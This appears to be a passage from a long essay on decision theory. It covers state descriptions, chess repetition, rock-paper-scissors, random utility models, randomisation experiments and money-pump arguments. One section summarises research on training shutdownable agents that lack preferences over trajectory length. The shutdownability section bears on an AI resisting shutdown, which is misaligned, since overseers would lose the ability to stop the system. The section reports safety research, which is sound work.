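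It is sufficient because the empty sequence gives the first condition, and any continuation of hm is also a continuation of h, which gives the second. It is also the coarsest sufficient description. If f is any sufficient description and f(h) = f(h′), then by the second condition the two histories still share a state after the same further move, and so after any sequence of further moves. By the first condition, the rules treat them alike at each step, so h ≈ h′. Therefore f never merges two histories that ≈ keeps apart.

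The idea comes from the theory of formal languages, where the Myhill–Nerode theorem uses it to find the smallest machine that recognises a given set of strings. Two beginnings of a string can share a machine state if, for every possible ending, the two completed strings are either both in the set or both outside it.

In chess the full move list is sufficient, but it keeps far more than the rules need. A capture removes a piece for good and a pawn never moves backwards, so no position from before the latest capture or pawn move can return. For the repetition rule we can drop all of them. The order of the later positions doesn't matter either, only how often each has appeared. A sufficient description therefore needs just three things:

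- the current position, including whose turn it is and the castling and en passant rights
- the number of single moves since the last capture or pawn move
- the number of times each position has appeared since then

The 75-move rule keeps this record short. While a game is in progress, at most 149 single moves have followed the last capture or pawn move, so the record covers at most 150 positions. The coarsest description is even smaller. For example, once a player has lost the right to castle, no position in which she had that right can recur, so the description can omit those positions.

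Before move 44, the record of the first rook ending contains four positions that have each appeared twice, while the record of the second game contains eight that have each appeared once. Both records give the same FEN string. FEN also includes the move number, which none of the rules considered here uses, so it separates some histories that the coarsest sufficient description merges. Neither description is therefore finer than the other.

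Seven (2026) recounts in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* that Christian Ewerhart introduced a state description for chess called the "z-position" in 2002. It adds to the current position the information about earlier play that the repetition and fifty-move rules require, so two games with equal z-positions have the same possible futures.

The same construction works for a player if T(h) also includes the move that she chooses after h. The answer then depends on the player. A player who never thinks about repetition may need no record of past positions, whereas someone who refuses to repeat any position even once needs a record of which positions have appeared. A player who follows superstitions about her earlier moves may need parts of the history that the rules ignore. (Designers of reward functions sometimes add a memory to the state for the same reason.)

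### Repetition does not change the value of chess

The game-theoretic value of chess is the result if both sides play perfectly: a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw. In a working paper dated 21 September 2026, Seven proved that this value is the same with or without the repetition rules.

László Kalmár proved in 1929 that a player who can force a win in a game of this general kind can do so without repeating a position. This does not rule out repetition as chess defines it, because Kalmár's positions had to include everything that can affect future play. In chess that includes the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which the repetition rule ignores. If a position returns four single moves later, this count has risen from, say, 20 to 24, so Kalmár's theorem treats the two occurrences as different positions.

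Seven's argument applies this count to chess without the repetition rules but otherwise unchanged. Here (P, n) means position P after n single moves without a capture or pawn move. If White can force a win from (P, n), she can also force one from P at any lower count, because the same moves work and the draws for lack of progress only come later. So every position from which she can force a win has a highest count, N(P), at which she can still do so.

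Now let White play in each position as if the count stood at N(P), choosing a move that would still win in that case. Suppose she makes a quiet move, meaning neither a capture nor a pawn move, and reaches Q. She would still be winning at Q with the count at N(P) + 1, and therefore

N(Q) ≥ N(P) + 1

The same holds for Black's quiet moves, since no reply by Black can escape from a position that White is winning. So N goes up with every quiet move. If some position P came back, all the moves in between would have been quiet, because captures and pawn moves cannot be undone. N(P) would then be greater than itself, which is impossible. So White's strategy never repeats a position, and since there are only finitely many positions, the game must end. White has kept a winning position throughout, so she wins. The same reasoning applies to Black.

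A player who can force a win without the repetition rules can therefore force one with them. Conversely, if she can force a win when repetition leads to a draw, her strategy must avoid every such draw, so it also wins without those rules. This holds even if the second appearance of a position is an automatic draw. The argument also works for any fixed limit on moves without progress, but Seven notes that it does not show that changing the limit would leave the value of chess unchanged.

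White's strategy in the proof depends only on the current position, so a perfect player who starts from a winning position can win without remembering earlier moves or even counting the quiet ones. A player who begins to play perfectly halfway through a careless game may not win, because positions from the careless part still count as earlier appearances. If White's only winning move leads to a position that has already appeared twice, she can no longer force a win, as in the example of positions S and R.

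### Irrelevant to the value, needed to describe the player

The value of a chess position depends on what perfect players can force, while a preference relation summarises what a particular player does. In the rook ending, White can force a win from the repeated position at both move 42 and move 44. At move 42 she could keep the win by moving either the rook or the king, so the position's value cannot explain why she moves the rook. At move 44 the same rook move would give Black the right to claim a draw. An observer who knows only that the position is winning cannot predict that she will change her move, but one who also knows how many times it has appeared before can.

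Defenders often rely on repetition too. A player who is behind may give check after check, with no prospect of checkmate, until the same position has appeared three times. The theorem shows that a perfect opponent with a winning position could have avoided this, but an actual opponent may not. The states can describe the defender's preference for a third appearance over a likely loss only if they record the first two.

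The rules can also depend on history that a player ignores. Chess limits the number of consecutive moves without a capture or pawn move, which may affect who can force a win, since some wins take a long time. But a beginner who has never heard of the rule may play the same way after 3 such moves as after 93. A description of that beginner's play can therefore omit the count, even though a description of the game must include it.

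## Behaviour that looks random: rock-paper-scissors and the time variable

In chess, the earlier moves that change a player's choice are part of the game. An agent can also respond to something outside the game, and its play may then look random.

In rock-paper-scissors, two players each show a shape at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, paper beats rock, and matching shapes tie. Suppose a program plays rock when its computer's clock reads 1736818026 and paper one second later. The clock uses Unix time, which counts the seconds since the start of 1970, so the two rounds take place just after 01:27 UTC on 14 January 2025.

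### Two choices, one second apart

Let the states be rock, paper and scissors. If something determined the program's choice each time, then preferences over these states cannot express its behaviour, as with the chess program, because it does not play paper in the first round but does in the second.

If the program chose by chance and could have played any shape in either round, the empty relation expresses its behaviour. But the same relation fits both a program that plays each shape a third of the time and one that plays rock 98% of the time, so an opponent can't use it to decide which shape to play.

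Now let a state be a pair consisting of the time and the shape. The two choices become

(1736818026, rock) ≻ (1736818026, paper)

(1736818027, paper) ≻ (1736818027, rock)

As in chess, the added detail removes the conflict. Scissors also rank below the chosen shape each time.

This relation has large gaps. Each second occurs once, and an observer sees only the program's top choice, so nobody can tell whether it would have played paper or scissors in the first round if rock had been forbidden. The program also never chooses between options at different seconds, because it can't decide now what to play a second ago, though it could compare some of them if it were allowed to wait before playing. Counting ties, there are 13 ways to rank three shapes, and three of these put rock alone at the top. The first round therefore leaves three possible rankings for its own second and all 13 for every later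 second, so even a table of a thousand past rounds doesn't help an opponent predict the next one.

### A clock with three readings

Dividing 1736818026 by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, and dividing the next second, 1736818027, leaves 1. Perhaps the program plays rock on remainder 0, paper on 1 and scissors on 2. This rule, "time modulo 3", fits both choices and needs only three states of the clock, whereas the table needs one for every second. It predicts scissors at 1736818028, so any other shape at that second would refute it.

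Two rounds are not enough to establish the rule. A program that plays rock on even seconds and paper on odd ones would have made the same two choices, and it would play rock next. Even if the program's choice depends only on the remainder modulo 3, two rounds don't show what it plays on remainder 2. Three consecutive seconds show its choice for all three remainders, and every later round then tests the rule. A program that chose each shape with probability 1/3 would pass ten such tests about once in 59,000 attempts. If the program is described by timestamps instead, every round needs a new entry, so no round can test the description.

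Combining three remainders with three shapes gives nine states, but three are enough. If rock is 0, paper is 1 and scissors is 2, the state can be defined as the shape's number minus the time, modulo 3. Every second, the menu offers states 0, 1 and 2, and the program takes 0. This description is neither finer nor coarser than the description by shapes, because it merges rock in the first round with paper in the second but separates rock in the first round from rock in the second. The ranking is now trivial, and everything that helps predict the program is in the definition of the states.

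A pseudo-random number generator works like this clock but has many more readings. If it stores a 32-bit number and takes no other input, it has at most 4,294,967,296 readings before its output repeats. An observer who sees only the shapes may need a very long record to find the rule.

### Random utility

An observer who cannot see the clock can still record how often the program plays each shape. Economists and psychologists often explain such frequencies with random utility models, in which a hidden variable selects a ranking of the options and the agent takes the highest-ranked option available. For the program, the hidden variable is the clock's remainder.

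To see the program's full rankings, suppose an experimenter sometimes forbids one shape to both players. If that rules out the program's first choice, it plays the next shape in the cycle rock, paper, scissors. On remainder 0 it ranks rock first, then paper, then scissors. On remainder 1 the ranking is paper, scissors, rock, and on remainder 2 it is scissors, rock, paper.

Write ρ(D, x) for the probability that the agent chooses x from the menu D. As Saito (2019), in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*, shows, random utility on a finite set of options amounts to a probability distribution ν over strict rankings, such that for every menu D and every x in D

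ρ(D, x) = ν(rankings that place x above everything else in D)

The same distribution ν has to work for every menu, which makes the theory falsifiable. If ν could change with the menu, the theory could match any choice probabilities.

Researchers often applied the theory to whole populations, with different people holding different rankings. *Repeated Choice* (Lu and Saito, 2020) gives it a foundation for a single agent who faces the same menu repeatedly. The agent's tastes depend on a state, such as its mood, that changes over time. The agent knows the process behind these changes, but the observer doesn't. The probability of choosing an option is the long-run share of occasions on which that option is best.

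Lu and Saito also show that an observer can misjudge someone's attitude to risk by ignoring that the choice is repeated. Suppose someone chooses every day between $3 for certain and an equal chance of $10 or nothing. She may be willing to gamble today because she can choose again tomorrow if she loses. If her aversion to risk is stronger than her wish for steady consumption, more frequent repetition makes her gamble more often. In some of their numerical examples, an agent who is almost surely risk-averse takes the gamble more than 95% of the time, so an observer who described the options only by today's money would conclude that she likes risk.

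### When a hidden ranking exists

Random utility implies regularity, which means that adding options to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. This holds because an option that ranks highest on the larger menu also ranks highest on any smaller menu that contains it. Regularity resembles the contraction condition for deterministic choice.

A stronger condition uses quantities known as Block–Marschak polynomials. For a menu D and an option x in it,

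K(D, x) = Σ (−1)^|E∖D| ρ(E, x)

The sum runs over every menu E that contains all of D, and |E∖D| is the number of options that E adds. If a suitable ν exists, K(D, x) is the probability that x ranks above the rest of D and below everything outside D.

This works because whenever a ranking places x at the top of D, x and all the options below it form a menu E that contains D. So ρ(D, x) is the sum, over all menus E that contain D, of the probability that x ranks above the rest of E and below every option outside E. The alternating signs cancel the terms for the larger menus and leave only the term for D.

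Henry Block and Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that random utility requires K(D, x) ≥ 0 for every D and x, because a probability cannot be negative. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, that a suitable ν exists whenever no K(D, x) is negative. Saito recounts that two economists published the same theorem in 1986, unaware that Falmagne had already published it in mathematical psychology.

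The clock program passes the test. For comparison, in the Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, each player chooses each shape with probability 1/3 when all three are allowed. If the experimenter forbids scissors to both players, both play paper, because it beats rock and never loses. By the same reasoning, both play scissors when rock is forbidden and rock when paper is forbidden.

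| Shapes allowed | Clock program, at a random second | Equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|
| rock, paper, scissors | each 1/3 | each 1/3 |
| rock, paper | rock 2/3, paper 1/3 | paper |
| paper, scissors | paper 2/3, scissors 1/3 | scissors |
| scissors, rock | scissors 2/3, rock 1/3 | rock |

When all three shapes are allowed, the clock program and the equilibrium player both play each shape a third of the time, so their frequencies don't distinguish them. For D = {rock, paper} and x = rock, the only larger menu adds scissors, so K is the probability of rock when scissors is not allowed minus its probability when scissors is allowed. For the clock program, K is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, the share of seconds on which it ranks scissors first, rock second and paper third. The program's other values of K are also non-negative. For the equilibrium player, K is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, because rock is worth playing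 only if the opponent might play scissors.

So a hidden variable that selects a ranking of shapes cannot reproduce the equilibrium player's choices if its distribution is the same for every menu. The player could still choose by a clock, consulting it only when all three shapes are allowed. The time, an omitted variable, would then determine every choice without supplying preferences over shapes. To supply those preferences, the states must also record what the opponent may play, just as Erna's polite choices at dinner required states that record whether any fruit remains.

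With three options, regularity alone guarantees that a suitable ν exists, but with four it does not. Suppose an agent chooses x over y half the time, and adding either z or w lowers the probability of x to 0.4. Under a suitable ν, the probability that x outranks y but z outranks x is then 0.1, and the same holds for w. Adding both can therefore lower the probability of x by at most 0.2, to 0.3. If the agent chooses x from all four options with probability only 0.2, regularity may still hold, but K({x, y}, x) is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1.

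Even when a hidden ranking exists, the choice frequencies may not identify it. Suppose one agent ranks four options a, b, c, d half the time and b, a, d, c the other half. A second agent ranks them a, b, d, c half the time and b, a, c, d the other half. The two agents never share a ranking, yet they choose each option with the same probability from every menu.

### Players whose totals look random

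People also play each shape in rock-paper-scissors about as often as they would in equilibrium, but their choices depend on past rounds. For *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) divided 360 students at Zhejiang University into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds for money. A computer paired the members at random in every round, and afterwards each player saw both shapes and her own payoff. A tie earned one point, a loss earned none, and a win earned 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100 points, depending on the group.

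Wang and colleagues excluded one group whose members did not change their choice often. On average, the remaining 354 players chose each option close to a third of the time (rock 36%, paper 33% and scissors 32%). Individuals varied more, with one player choosing rock 11% of the time and another 68%.

The order of the choices was far from random. Players were more likely to repeat their last shape than to switch in either direction, and they had a strong tendency to repeat after a win. After a loss, in the groups where a win earned at least two points, players were most likely to choose the shape that would have beaten the opponent's last one. For instance, a player whose rock had just lost to paper tended to play scissors next.

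These habits also affected the groups, in which the most popular shape tended to move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A full cycle took 32 to 56 rounds on average, depending on the payoff for winning. To explain this, Wang and colleagues modelled players whose chances of repeating or switching depend only on whether they won, tied or lost the last round. They estimated these chances from the data and compared the model's cycles per round with the observed ones.

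| Points for a win | Observed | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 9 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

A rival model, in which a player's next shape depends only on her own last shape, predicted almost no cycling. The evidence from other experimental designs is mixed. Wang and colleagues report that Timothy Cason and co-workers found persistent cycles in similar games when players could change their action at any time, but little or no cycling when they played in separate rounds.

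In the long run, players in the successful model choose each shape exactly a third of the time, as in equilibrium, but their payoffs can differ. When a win is worth a great deal, a group using the best response probabilities Wang and colleagues found would earn about 10% more per player than a group in equilibrium, because fewer rounds would end in ties.

If the states are shapes, the result of the last round is a hidden variable. Adding it to the states helps less than adding the clock did, because a player who has just won may still choose any of the three shapes, so the only relation that expresses her behaviour is still the empty one. The last result does help predict how likely she is to choose each shape, but a preference relation can't express those probabilities. Suppose she repeats a winning shape half the time and switches to each of the others a quarter of the time. An opponent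 who knows this can play the shape that beats her last one and win half of the rounds after she wins, whereas no one can average more than a third against an equilibrium player.

### People who change their answers

A changing mood could explain why people answer the same question differently in the morning and the afternoon, but it is a less natural explanation if they change their answer within a minute. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva used this difference to test theories of random choice on 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles.

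The students answered ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries. Each lottery paid tokens, worth five cents each, depending on the roll of a fair four-sided die. In six of the questions one lottery was clearly better, and the other four were hard. In one of the hard questions, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two.

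In the first part of the experiment, each question came up several times with other questions in between, and nobody told the students to expect repetitions. Across three identical repetitions, 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one question. In a later part, seven of the questions appeared three times in a row, and the students knew this beforehand. Even then, 71% changed at least one answer. The changes were almost only on the hard questions. In the later part, 70% of the students changed their answer to a hard question and 6% to an easy one.

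The students had no financial reason to build a portfolio, because the experimenters paid them for a single round drawn at random from these two parts. They also did not learn their winnings until the end. Yet 79% of those who changed their answers in consecutive repetitions wrote in a questionnaire that they had done so deliberately, and many mentioned hedging or diversification.

In one version of each question, the students could pay one token (five cents) to have the computer flip a coin to choose between the lotteries. Someone who maximises expected utility would never pay for this, because an even mixture of two lotteries is no better than the better of the two. But 29% of the students paid at least once.

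Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the randomness was deliberate. In their classification, 61% of the students changed answers in both parts in the way expected from deliberate randomisation, while 23% did so only when the repetitions were far apart, as one would expect if moods or errors were responsible. A further 6% never changed an answer. To reach their conclusion, they assume that a person's hidden ranking stays fixed during three consecutive questions. They acknowledge that their data can't exclude rankings that change from one question to the next.

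When the stakes were ten times as high, half of a new set of participants still changed their answers to a hard question repeated three times in a row. In two further experiments, 34% did so when choosing between payments at different dates and 42% when dividing money among participants. The same economists, Agranov and Ortoleva, stress again in their survey *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022) that people randomise almost exclusively when neither option is clearly better.

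Later evidence is less favourable to the deliberate account. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations of why people choose mixtures. Stochastic choice accounted for most of the observations, while preferences for a mixture over its components and incomplete preferences each explained a small proportion.

### Random choice as a lack of preference

Researchers disagree about what random choice implies for preferences. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) define an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them stochastically. They use this definition in training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, as Thornley proposed.

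Their agents move around a small grid and collect coins. By default a run ends after a fixed number of steps, but an agent can make it longer by stepping on a button. The training consists of many short runs in series. The reward for collecting coins falls each time the agent chooses a length that it has already chosen in the series. In the i-th run, with k possible lengths, the reward is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × (coins collected ÷ most coins available at that length)

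Here N is the number of earlier runs of that length in the series, and λ is 0.9.

If an agent has two runs, chooses between two lengths in each, and collects all available coins, its first run earns 1. Its second earns about 0.95 if it repeats the length and 1.05 if it changes. An agent that always chooses the same length therefore earns 1.95 in total, while one that alternates earns 2.05. But the agent cannot tell which run it is in, so it cannot alternate. The most it can earn on average is 2.00, by choosing each length with probability 1/2. The agents trained with this reward learned to choose stochastically between lengths and to collect coins effectively at each.

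In the rock-paper-scissors example the observer lacks the relevant variable, while here the agent lacks it. The number of the run is available to the experimenters, but adding it to the states would not make the agent's choices predictable, because the agent does not respond to it. (Random policies can also help an agent whose states merge situations that call for different actions.)

An agent on an ordinary computer usually makes its random choices with a pseudo-random generator. If the states include the generator's stored number, each choice of length again looks like a strict preference, as in the chess example. So under Thornley and colleagues' definition, whether an agent lacks a preference depends on how the states are described. Their purpose gives a reason to leave the stored number out. They want an agent that will not give anything up to make one length more likely than another,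 and a single choice that merely follows the generator's output is no evidence that the agent would do so.

### Random choice as a preference for mixing

People who pay for a coin flip between two lotteries seem to prefer the mixture to either lottery, so it is hard to describe them as merely lacking a preference. Mark Machina suggested in 1985 that random choice might come from a preference for mixtures, and Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues later developed the idea into a formal model.

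In the version that Agranov and Ortoleva describe, the agent has several utility functions and is unsure which to use. For each one, she works out the certain sum of money that would be as good as a given lottery, and she values the lottery at the smallest of these sums. Suppose she has two utility functions. Lottery A is worth a certain $10 by the first and $4 by the second, and lottery B is worth $4 by the first and $10 by the second, so she values each lottery at $4. If an even mixture of A and B is worth $6 by both functions, she values it at $6 and chooses it. An observer who records only A or B sees inconsistent choices, but with mixtures as the states, she strictly prefers the even mixture to either lottery.

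*Deliberately Stochastic*, a 2019 paper on this approach, also cites evidence from outside the laboratory. Applicants to German universities must submit several rankings of the universities, although only one ranking will count. Nadja Dwenger and colleagues found that a significant fraction of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted one another, even where they had no strategic reason to. A mood that changes over time is a poor explanation, since the applicants submitted all their rankings together.

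The two readings predict different responses when one option improves. Someone who values the mixture will stop mixing once one lottery becomes good enough, because the mixture then contains too much of the worse one. The trained agents should keep choosing between lengths at random no matter how many coins one length offers, because the training aims to remove every preference between different lengths.

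### Is all randomness due to omitted variables?

A determinist may deny that any of the agent's choices are random. On this view, something in the world fixed each choice, and the agent looks random in a model only because the model's states leave out whatever fixed it. The examples of the clock and the pseudo-random generator support this view, since in each case adding one variable to the states makes every choice predictable.

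The table of timestamps is not evidence of a hidden variable, because numbering the occasions can fit any record of choices, including one produced by pure chance. Suppose a second program has no clock and could have played any shape at 1736818026, but happened to play rock. It would be wrong to say that this program preferred rock to paper at that second, because it was willing to play any of the three shapes. The same statement would be correct for the clock program. Both programs have the same entry in the table, and no later round can distinguish them, because that second will not occur again. Evidence for a hidden variable has to come from something that recurs, like the remainder modulo 3, or from inspecting the mechanism.

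Physics leaves the general question open. Quantum mechanics gives only a probability that a photon will pass through a half-silvered mirror instead of reflecting from it, and some random number generators use this. Experiments based on John Bell's work rule out hidden variables that act only locally, provided the experimenters' choice of measurements is independent of those variables. Most physicists would not call the remaining uncertainty a defect in the description of the photon.

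David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics is deterministic and allows nonlocal influences. If it is correct, the exact initial positions of the particles were always a variable that fixed the choices of a program that picked its shapes by photon. But the theory also implies that nobody can learn those positions precisely enough to predict better than the ordinary quantum probabilities allow. An opponent could in principle add the positions to the states, but would still win only a third of the rounds.

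## Preference cycles and what money pumps leave out of the state

Preferences can run in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. Suppose that in 1955 an academic is considering three contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000 a year
- B: assistant professor at $6,000
- C: associate professor at $5,500

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a woman comparing three jobs, A, B and C. She prefers B to A because it pays much more, C to B because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and A to C for the same reason. The story is based on an example that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955 and credited to Norman Dalkey.

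She can always choose when a dean offers her only two contracts at a time, but if all three were on offer, she would prefer another contract to whichever one she picked.

### Three trades and three dollars

In Gustafsson's story the dean takes a bribe of $20 for each swap. Here he takes $1, and the academic starts with $10.

| Trade | Contract afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | A | $10 |
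| pays $1 to swap A for B | B | $9 |
| pays $1 to swap B for C | C | $8 |
| pays $1 to swap C for A | A | $7 |

She has her first contract back and $3 less, and the dean can make the same offers again. Philosophers say he is using her as a money pump, a term that dates from 1965. A money-pump argument is meant to show that certain preferences are irrational because, in some possible situation, they would lead an otherwise rational person to pay for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson requires that the person know in advance which offers are coming, since even a rational person can lose money to someone who knows more.

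She could avoid the money pump by never paying for a swap. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up some small amount to get it.

### Is returning to A a loss?

In *a confusion about preference orderings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that drawing this story as a loop through A, B and C leaves out the very thing that makes it bad. The argument has four steps:

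1. The states include everything that the agent's preferences depend on. An agent that prefers B to A does so however it reached A, and however often it has been there.
2. An agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A is therefore exactly where it started. By its own preferences it has lost nothing, even after 10,000 rounds.
3. If the agent cares about money, the states must include money. The academic starts in "A with $10" and ends in "A with $7", which are different states.
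4. She would like to go from "A with $7" back to "A with $10", but nobody will give her the $3. Her preferences form a cycle, but her trades do not.

When the state includes money, nostalgebraist pictures the trades as a corkscrew that passes A repeatedly, with less money each time. On this view, the harm in a money pump depends on the fact that money doesn't appear from nowhere, which is a fact about the world that the agent can know and plan around.

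Adding money to the states does not make her preferences consistent, however. They still form a cycle, now with four states:

(B, $9) ≻ (A, $10)

(C, $8) ≻ (B, $9)

(A, $7) ≻ (C, $8)

(A, $10) ≻ (A, $7)

Including the academic's money in the state does not remove the cycle, because her preferences among the contracts are the same however much money she has. This differs from the chess example, where including the number of repetitions turned conflicting choices into a single ranking.

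Careful defenders of the argument include money in the outcome. Gustafsson, for example, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and he treats A with less money as a different outcome from A. The third step's objection therefore applies to the three-letter diagram but not to his version of the argument.

### Can planning prevent the loss?

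The post also distinguishes preferring a state from moving to it. Suppose an agent prefers C to A and A to B. It is in A and can reach C only by going through B. If it can plan even slightly, it moves to B, even though it prefers A.

An agent with cyclic preferences can likewise refuse a swap to something it prefers if it sees where the swaps are leading. If we instead assume that agents always take any step to a state they prefer, the academic would lose her $3, but the agent in the simple example would stay in A forever. According to nostalgebraist, the bad behaviour in both cases comes from assuming that the agent can't plan.

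The post does not settle what a planner with cyclic preferences should do. A footnote suggests that planning may be impossible for such an agent, because it has no overall ranking from which to choose a goal. That would be a reason to avoid cycles separate from the danger of exploitation.

Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the simple pump. Suppose the academic knows about the three trades and that the dean will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can reason backwards from the last trade, where she would pay to swap C for A and end with (A, $7). She would therefore refuse the second trade, because she prefers keeping (B, $9) to ending with (A, $7). That means accepting the first trade gets her (B, $9), which she prefers to keeping (A, $10), so she accepts it and pays only once.

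A commenter on the post describes a case in which uncertainty brings back some of the danger. A diner with cyclic tastes in pizza has ordered, and the waiter rolls a die. On a six, the diner may change his order for $1, and the waiter rolls again. On any other number, the kitchen makes the pizza. Each change is probably the last, so the diner pays every time he gets the chance. If the waiter rolls three sixes in a row, which happens once in 216 meals, the diner is back to his original order with $3 less.

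A better-designed pump works even against someone who foresees every offer. Earlier pumps of this kind relied on people trusting their own future rationality even after they had acted irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this by using decision problems in which the move that backward reasoning recommends always ends the problem. In the version in Gustafsson's book, adapted here to the academic's contracts, the dean announces three offers, and each comes only if she has refused the one before:

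1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for C, free of charge.
3. Swap A for B, free of charge.

If she reached the third offer, she would take B. The second offer is therefore a choice between C now and B later, and she would take C. So the first offer is a choice between A with $9 and C with $10, and she pays because she is willing to give up $1 to have A instead of C. Yet if she had refused all three offers, she would have kept A and her $10.

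This reasoning assumes that at each offer she considers only what she can still get. Gustafsson calls this assumption decision-tree separability, meaning that whether a choice is rational does not depend on parts of the decision problem that are no longer reachable. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, another forum post, objects to this assumption because someone who remembers her plan to refuse all three offers could carry it out. Whether planning protects her from the money pump therefore depends on whether her earlier decisions are allowed to affect her later ones.

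### Preferences between whole histories

Several commenters on nostalgebraist's post said that it attaches preferences to the wrong things. Richard Kennaway argued that decision theory has no sequences of actions in it, so an agent in effect chooses once, among entire futures. Another commenter used this to defend the theory, arguing that preferences are between complete courses of events, past and future included, or between sets of them when the details don't matter. On this view, an agent that keeps going round from A to B to C may like a history of that kind, and it can be rational even if it pays for every round, because it gets the history it prefers.

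The commenter nevertheless thinks that money pumps work as long as there is a slightly worse version of A that the agent still prefers to C, and the agent's past trades don't change what it now wants. An example about shirts shows how to tell a real cycle from a preference that varies with time.

Suppose a man likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and pays $1 every Saturday and every Monday to swap shirts. He spends about $104 a year going back and forth, and someone who recorded only the colours would see him contradict himself. Once the states include the day, his preferences are consistent:

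(Saturday, green) ≻ (Saturday, red)

(Monday, red) ≻ (Monday, green)

Suppose a man holds a ticket for a red shirt to wear next Monday. For that day he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. He swaps his ticket for a yellow one, swaps that for a green one, and then pays $1 to get the red one back. All his preferences concern the same Monday, so adding the day to the states doesn't remove the cycle. He has only exchanged tickets, so he hasn't worn a yellow or green shirt along the way. If he cares only about money and what he wears on which day, he has paid $1 for nothing.

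The reply did not persuade nostalgebraist. If the theory were really about complete histories, money pumps would be a misunderstanding of the subject, yet many decision theorists take them seriously. Nobody ever chooses between two full specifications of the rest of their life. Someone who had to would work out an answer from preferences about the individual events, and those are the preferences people actually use. The theory would also have little left to say. If "A" stands for an entire history, everything that happens in it is hidden inside the label, and someone whose preferences changed senselessly from moment to moment would break no rule. (With histories as states, a preference relation can in fact be found for any behaviour whatever.)

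The commenter answered that using histories doesn't require anyone to think about every detail. People are indifferent to most details, so they can compare large sets of histories, such as all those where they wear red next Monday and have $1,000. Such a set is a state in the sense used here. This answers the complaint that the choices are unrealistic, but it also means that the money pump depends on how the histories are grouped. If every history were its own state, having a red ticket after three swaps would be a different state from having one before them, and the man could consistently prefer green to one but not the other.

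### Redescribing the outcome

Gustafsson considers this escape in the case of the three announced offers. The academic could distinguish "A with $9" from "A with $9, when she could have kept A with $10". She might prefer the plain version to C but prefer C to the version with the missed opportunity. She would then refuse the first offer, and the dean would get nothing.

Gustafsson replies that if people may redescribe outcomes without limit, no sequence of choices could count against anyone's rationality. He therefore adds a principle limiting which differences between outcomes a description may use. Suppose an agent planned to refuse every offer and has reached the third, where she can keep A or take B. She may say that she prefers "A, having kept to my plan" to "B, having abandoned it". Gustafsson argues that this difference doesn't qualify, because the bare fact that she once made a plan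 gives her no reason to follow it, and she would be irrational to care about it for its own sake. He treats a missed chance to keep A for free in the same way, as a sunk cost.

He accepts that this goes beyond a formal theory, because it tells people what they may care about, as well as how their preferences must fit together. The restriction is hard to justify on the behavioural reading of preference. A woman who does care about her plans will refuse the dean's offers, and a model of her choices has to include those plans. One can call her concern foolish, but her choices are consistent and the dean cannot profit from them.

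Gustafsson and nostalgebraist largely agree on how a finer description affects the argument, but they draw different conclusions. According to nostalgebraist, the money pump depends on assumptions about the world and the agent's ability to plan, which a diagram of preferences doesn't contain. Gustafsson keeps the argument by restricting which descriptions are allowed.

### When the route matters

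Some agents' choices depend on their past even though the agents don't care about plans or sunk costs. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that likes both pepperoni and mushroom pizza but won't trade either for the other. If the states are just the toppings, the agent seems to have no ranking of the two. If the state also records which pizza the agent held before the offer, each refusal is a strict preference for keeping that pizza.

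The relevant variable can also be inside the agent. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth's remedy is to split any state in which future choices depend on how the agent got there, and to repeat this until no such state is left:

(New York, from Washington) ≻ (Boston, from Washington)

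(Boston, from Philadelphia) ≻ (New York, from Philadelphia)

The two choices no longer conflict, but now no choice could reveal a preference between the two versions of New York, because the traveller can't swap having come from Washington for having come from Philadelphia.

Wentworth's main example is a financial market, whose internal variable is the distribution of wealth among the traders. If some traders prefer shares and others prefer bonds, the market's overall portfolio at given prices depends on which traders have become rich. The market cannot reach a different distribution by trading, because the traders who would lose refuse. The market therefore has no utility function, although nobody can pump money out of it.

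More generally, Wentworth argues that an agent whose preferences between full states contain no cycle behaves like a committee in which each member has a utility function and can veto any change. The pizza agent behaves like a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms.

The main objection is that such a committee turns down trades that would leave every member better off on average. Wentworth's argument leaves out uncertainty. For example, a coin toss might decide which pizza the committee starts with. If the coin lands heads, it starts with one mushroom pizza and can swap it for two pepperoni pizzas. If it lands tails, it starts with one pepperoni pizza and can swap it for two mushroom pizzas. Each swap takes away one member's only pizza, so that member vetoes it, and the committee averages half a pizza of each kind. If the members had agreed before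 the toss to accept either swap, they would average one of each, twice as much for both.

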